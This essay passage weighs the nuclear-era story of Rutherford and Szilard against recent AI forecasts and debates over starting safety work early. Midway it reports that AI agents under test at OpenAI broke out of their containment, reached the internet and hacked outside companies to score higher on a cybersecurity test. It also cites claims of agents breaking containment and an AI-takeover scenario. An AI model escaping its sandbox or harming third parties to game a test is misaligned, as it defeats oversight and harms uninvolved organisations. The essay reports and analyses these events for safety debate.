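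AI companies have so far let outsiders see a fair amount of their work. Patel cites figures from Anthropic, which reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three months inside the company and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. The public had no comparable information about the atomic bomb in 1944. But Anthropic published its figures in September, so most of the rise had happened before outsiders heard of it.

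### How recent AI forecasts turned out

The examples from physics and aviation don't show whether AI experts tend to underestimate or overestimate progress in their own field. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, provides a rough comparison of several groups' forecasts with what happened over the past 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

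Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

The largest forecasting error was also in mathematics. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026. A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute had come closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially,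 by 2040.

The forecast was wrong by nearly thirty years and was made less than two years before the event, so it is as bad as any of the usual examples of failed forecasts. It also came from a survey with over a thousand respondents, so one person's mood can't explain the error. It is much better evidence than the Rutherford story that AI experts' long timelines deserve little trust.

But anybody could watch the recent progress in AI, unlike the idea that came to Szilard as he crossed the road. Patel describes models that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could hardly solve any problems from a high-school competition in 2024, and reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2025. In early 2026 they were solving open problems, though perhaps ones that no one had tried very hard to solve. Todd blames some of his own errors on not knowing whether the faster progress that began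 in 2024 would last, and on misreading test scores, since going from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. These are mistakes about the speed of a trend, and no single missing idea explains them.

Not every recent forecast underestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they later revised to roughly 75%. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd says they were right. Forecasts about test scores and revenue over 18 months are only indirect evidence about AGI.

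### When many experts no longer dismiss AGI

Rutherford's remark came from the most eminent person in his field, whereas several of the most eminent people in AI are now giving warnings. A 2025 essay in UnHerd compares the disagreement about AI with the one between Soddy and Rutherford. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists often called the godfathers of AI, warn that AI could cause human extinction, while the third, Yann LeCun, has called this "preposterously ridiculous". The essay uses the example of an educated person in the early 1930s who can't check the physics and has to decide whom to believe. It concludes that serious uncertainty was the right response then and is the right response to AI now.

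The essay's comparison describes 1933 more fairly than Russell's version because it includes Soddy, who turned out to be right. But Soddy and Rutherford disagreed about whether a technology was possible, while the three AI pioneers disagree about whether AGI would be deadly. Someone could expect AGI next year and think it harmless, so the comparison provides little evidence about when AGI will arrive.

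Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive now vary widely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He changed his mind in November, largely because of progress in mathematics, and now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

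Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo differed mainly over what happens once AI can do AI research. Erdil sees a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI systems could speed up their own improvement by a factor of ten or more by continually finding more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of computing power. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

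The later dates come from larger groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, with the experts giving a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The panel answered in April and May, before AI solved the Millennium problem.

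Even these cautious forecasters do not dismiss the possibility as Rutherford did. Their 20% chance within thirteen years is twice the 10% that Fermi called remote. Russell was replying to people who said that the experts saw no cause for concern, and by the end of 2026 it is hard to find a survey of experts that supports that claim.

There has also been plenty of warning. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and other computer scientists used to say AI wouldn't take over the world out of nowhere, and that the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved Millennium problems. He writes that these "wild prophecies have come true", and complains that people who once named such signs now say they always expected them and are waiting for something else. Yudkowsky had predicted a similar reaction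 in 2017. He compared the evidence for AGI to smoke coming from under a door, which people can always argue about, and said no alarm would make everyone agree it was time to act.

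## Whether safety work should start before experts agree

If no alarm will ever make everyone agree that it is time to act, people who wait for agreement may never start. Russell argues in his last two steps that the stakes with AGI are very high and preparation is slow (step 4), so safety work should begin before experts agree that AGI is near (step 5). Both steps could be right even if we can learn very little about AI from Rutherford's mistake.

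### How long the work takes

Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, once compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell replied in 2019 that even a distant danger can need attention now, because when to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to work on it. Russell expects that a worldwide emergency project would begin at once, because "we can't say in advance how much time is needed".

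Russell also thinks Ng picked the wrong comparison, because companies are spending huge sums on making AI more capable, while nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. He compares AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

Unlike the asteroid, AGI has no known arrival date, so delaying safety work raises the chance of being caught unprepared. Suppose a safety problem needs 15 years of work, and the breakthrough that makes AGI possible has a 2% chance of coming in any given year. The chance of 15 years passing without the breakthrough is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, so if work starts now, there is about a 26% chance that the breakthrough comes first. If work starts in ten years, it will finish 25 years from now, and that chance rises to about 40%.

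Waiting ten years would do no harm if we could be sure that no breakthrough would come for 25 years. But as the 1933 story shows, we can't be sure of that just because an expert dismisses the possibility.

The example assumes that early work is as useful as later work, which is doubtful when nobody knows what the systems will look like. If half of the first ten years' work turns out to be useless, the whole job takes 20 years and the chance of being too late is 33%. If nine-tenths of it is useless, the job takes 24 years and the chance is 38%, only about one percentage point lower than if the work had started ten years later. Later researchers may also work faster because they can study real systems. If waiting ten years cut the remaining job from 15 years to five, starting early would not finish the work any sooner.

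In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) argues that a developer who put off safety work until just before its system reached AGI would have almost no time to do it. Because Soviet spies were so successful, he thinks key ideas would leak to rivals within roughly two months to two years, even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos, where the United States designed the bomb. The leading developer could not then pause for long to work on safety without being overtaken.

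### Objections to starting early

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that most very early work would be wasted. In *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), a review of the book, he points out that Russell guessed superintelligent AI was about eighty years away. Nobody knows even roughly how such systems will be organised. They might be many separate services, none of which acts on a global scale. Hanson says that people have almost always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent particular failures. He rejects the asteroid comparison because astronomers would know what was coming and when. He instead compares the situation to hearing about the abstract possibility of nuclear weapons in 1500. In such cases, he thinks it is usually best to save general resources and wait to learn more.

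Hanson also complains that Russell asks for much more than he admits. Russell approvingly quotes a remark that sceptics and believers both want a few bright people to start working on the problem. But he also wants the whole field to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives, which would be very expensive. Hanson is right that these are different requests. A small chance of an early breakthrough is reason enough to pay a few researchers, but rebuilding a field needs a much stronger case.

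Russell's best reply is that the dangerous design was already known. His 2019 article criticises the "standard model", in which people give a machine an objective, which it then optimises. AI researchers were already building machines this way. Simpler machines need value alignment too, and Russell gave domestic robots and self-driving cars as examples in a short piece for Edge.

Some early work did prove useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better, and OpenAI later used this approach to train ChatGPT. But today's language models first learn by predicting text, unlike the dangerous machine described in the 2014 essay. Hanson was therefore partly right about the design, but the year 1500 is a poor comparison now that many forecasters expect AGI within a few decades or sooner.

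Steven Pinker doubts that safety needs a separate effort. He debated Russell on *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. Pinker argued that engineers already build safety into what they make, and he quoted Russell's own remark that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down: "They just call it building bridges." Car designers, for example, want speed but also fit brakes and a catalytic converter. Pinker said that nobody would give an untested system one vaguely worded goal and control over the planet's infrastructure, and that a machine that flooded a town to regulate the water behind a dam would not be intelligent.

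Russell answered that adding more goals doesn't solve the problem. However many goals a designer lists, together they amount to a ranking of possible futures, and the list will always leave something out. Nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, but plenty of people would be upset if a machine changed it. He also doubted that testing could catch every failure. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of sums and still missed an arithmetic bug, and a system that acts in the world is much harder to test. Russell said the culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could go wrong, so its existence isn't a reason for them to stop.

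Pinker's point about testing looks weaker after an incident at OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the company revealed in July that AI agents it was testing had broken out of their closed test environment, got onto the internet and hacked two or more outside companies. They did this to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Pinker had thought it absurd that an intelligent system would pursue one goal regardless of its other effects, but these agents did something close to that while being tested. He could fairly reply that hacking into companies is very far from causing human extinction.

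Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected that gloomy predictions about AI often ignore benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Russell compares this to accusing nuclear safety engineers of being against electricity. He adds that nobody would be building AI if it had no benefits, and that people will lose those benefits if the risks aren't dealt with. As evidence, he cites nuclear power, where the world added about a tenth as much net capacity per year from 1991 to 2010 as it had just before the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

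Pinker draws the opposite lesson from nuclear power. He thinks the harm came from exaggerated fear, which kept countries from using a technology that would have helped against climate change. But even if he is right, it took accidents to make people so afraid, and good safety work would have prevented some of those accidents. Etzioni's objection applies better to frightening headlines than to research. It also applies to a slowdown, which would delay the medical benefits along with the dangers.

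### Very small probabilities

In 2014 Russell asked only for a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of disaster. Pinker's most effective objection is that a standard this low would justify work on almost anything. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it above zero is also infinitely bad on average. He asks whether we should also guard against the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils" that nibble everyone to death. He adds that clever people would meanwhile be neglecting pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

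Russell replied that people would be right to question the gerbils too if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed them by the billion. The difference is real, since nobody is trying to make the gerbils. But his reply replaces the 2014 standard with a stricter one, under which a danger deserves attention if people are working hard on something that could plausibly cause it.

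The argument also needs to show that the safety work is worth its cost. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe, *r* the share of that risk that the work would remove, *L* the loss and *C* the cost of the work, including the value of whatever else the same people could have done. The work is worth doing if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is infinite, safety work on AI and safety work on gerbils both pass this test, so we can't use it to choose between them.

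Suppose the loss is eight billion lives. If AI has a 1% chance of causing it and safety work removes 1% of that risk, the work saves 800,000 lives on average. If killer gerbils have a one in a million billion chance of causing it, removing 1% of that risk saves less than a ten-millionth of a life on average. So Russell needs a *p* that isn't tiny, but he doesn't need infinite stakes. His argument about badly specified objectives gives a reason to think *p* isn't tiny, though he doesn't put a number on it. He also needs evidence that early work would reduce the danger, which means an *r* above zero. Szilard's example is relevant again here, because he spent years trying to reduce the danger of his own idea.

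### Szilard's precautions

Katja Grace's case study *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* examines the claim that Szilard saw a dangerous technology coming years ahead and successfully reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions. She found that several of his predictions were right. He foresaw the chain reaction, bombs thousands of times as powerful as any then in use, and the part they might play in the conflict with Germany. But she also found that his precautions achieved much less than the claim suggests.

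Szilard's first precaution was the secret patent. Grace found it unclear whether he wanted it to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, and concluded that it did neither. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, tells Grace he thinks Szilard was trying to get British officials to fund research. They had little reason to, because the patent relied on a nuclear reaction that nobody had yet observed. Wellerstein also says people at the time saw Szilard, "perhaps accurately", as kind of a crank.

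AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) treats the patent as a reasonably good match for AI safety work. Szilard acted against a new kind of danger, perhaps fifteen years before he expected it, when most scientists weren't worried. That similarity makes the patent a discouraging precedent.

Szilard had more success after the discovery of fission, when he asked other physicists not to publish results that could help Germany. Many agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. His team published its measurements of the neutrons from fission in the spring of 1939, and Grace concludes that this prompted several powers to start nuclear programmes. Szilard also persuaded Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about how well graphite worked in a reactor. The Germans had measured graphite inaccurately and relied instead on heavy water, which was hard to get. According to Ord, Fermi's silence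 probably kept them relying on heavy water, although Soviet scientists published good figures for graphite, which the Germans don't seem to have noticed.

Grace concludes that, based on what people could have expected at the time, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project. They may not have made much difference, since the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

Szilard also pressed for the bomb to be built. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to warn that Germany might make atomic bombs and to suggest that the United States pursue them. Roosevelt set up a committee, but the government spent only $15 million in the first three years, compared with $1.8 billion in the next three. Grace and Wellerstein both doubt that the letter caused the later acceleration. Wellerstein mainly credits British scientists, who convinced their American colleagues in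 1941 that a bomb was practical.

Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing." By 1945 Szilard was petitioning against dropping the bomb on Japan without first giving the country an informed chance to surrender. Ord thinks racing Germany was reasonable given what the scientists knew, but he isn't sure their efforts did good overall. People who start work early because they fear a technology may end up helping to build it, as Szilard did.

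The patent supports Hanson's view that action taken too early achieves little. But Wellerstein thinks five years of thinking about chain reactions helped Szilard see quickly what fission meant and act on it. His advantage in the physics was small, because Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility within about a week of each other. Szilard stood out because he had also thought about what to do next.

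He was mostly trying to keep a weapon from an enemy, whereas Russell wants to make the technology itself safe. The Manhattan Project offers a closer precedent. In the summer of 1942, three years before the first test, Edward Teller noticed that an explosion's heat might set off a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to tell his superior, and further calculations soon convinced the physicists that it couldn't happen. Pinker could point out that the bomb's own designers did this work, and Russell could point out that somebody had to raise an alarming possibility first. But the physicists could calculate the answer, and nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligent AI.

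### The dispute in 2026

Safety research is now well under way, and people mostly disagree about whether it is keeping pace with AI's capabilities and whether development should slow down. In his debate with Pinker, Russell said he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us. He thought we would probably get early warnings, and that if we couldn't solve the problem, we would put very strong restrictions on further development. His reasoning is hard to reconcile with the moonshine story, in which the breakthrough comes without warning, and it also depends on people acting on the warnings they get.

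Axios reports that the July break-ins forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to protect itself.

A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The Decoder notes that the letter doesn't call for a pause. Its signatories want a way to coordinate because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They are applying the lead-time principle to the tools for slowing development, which also take time to build.

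In the worked example, slowing AI development lowers the annual chance of a breakthrough. Suppose five years of safety work remain and the breakthrough now has a 20% chance of coming each year. The chance that it comes before the work is finished is about 67%. Finishing the work a year sooner reduces this to 59%, while a slowdown that halves the annual chance to 10% reduces it to 41%. When AGI might be close, slowing down can therefore help more than speeding up safety research, although it also delays the benefits that Etzioni and Pinker care about.

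In September 2026, the state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws asked for more than the letter had. In a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they called on the companies to immediately work together to pace development until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems.

Outsiders would find that hard to check at present, because they depend on what the companies let them see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, though it redacted nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more of the company's private data.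 METR judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Tools for slowing down will help only if companies can tell when to use them, and METR's word "plausible" is not a clear signal to slow down.
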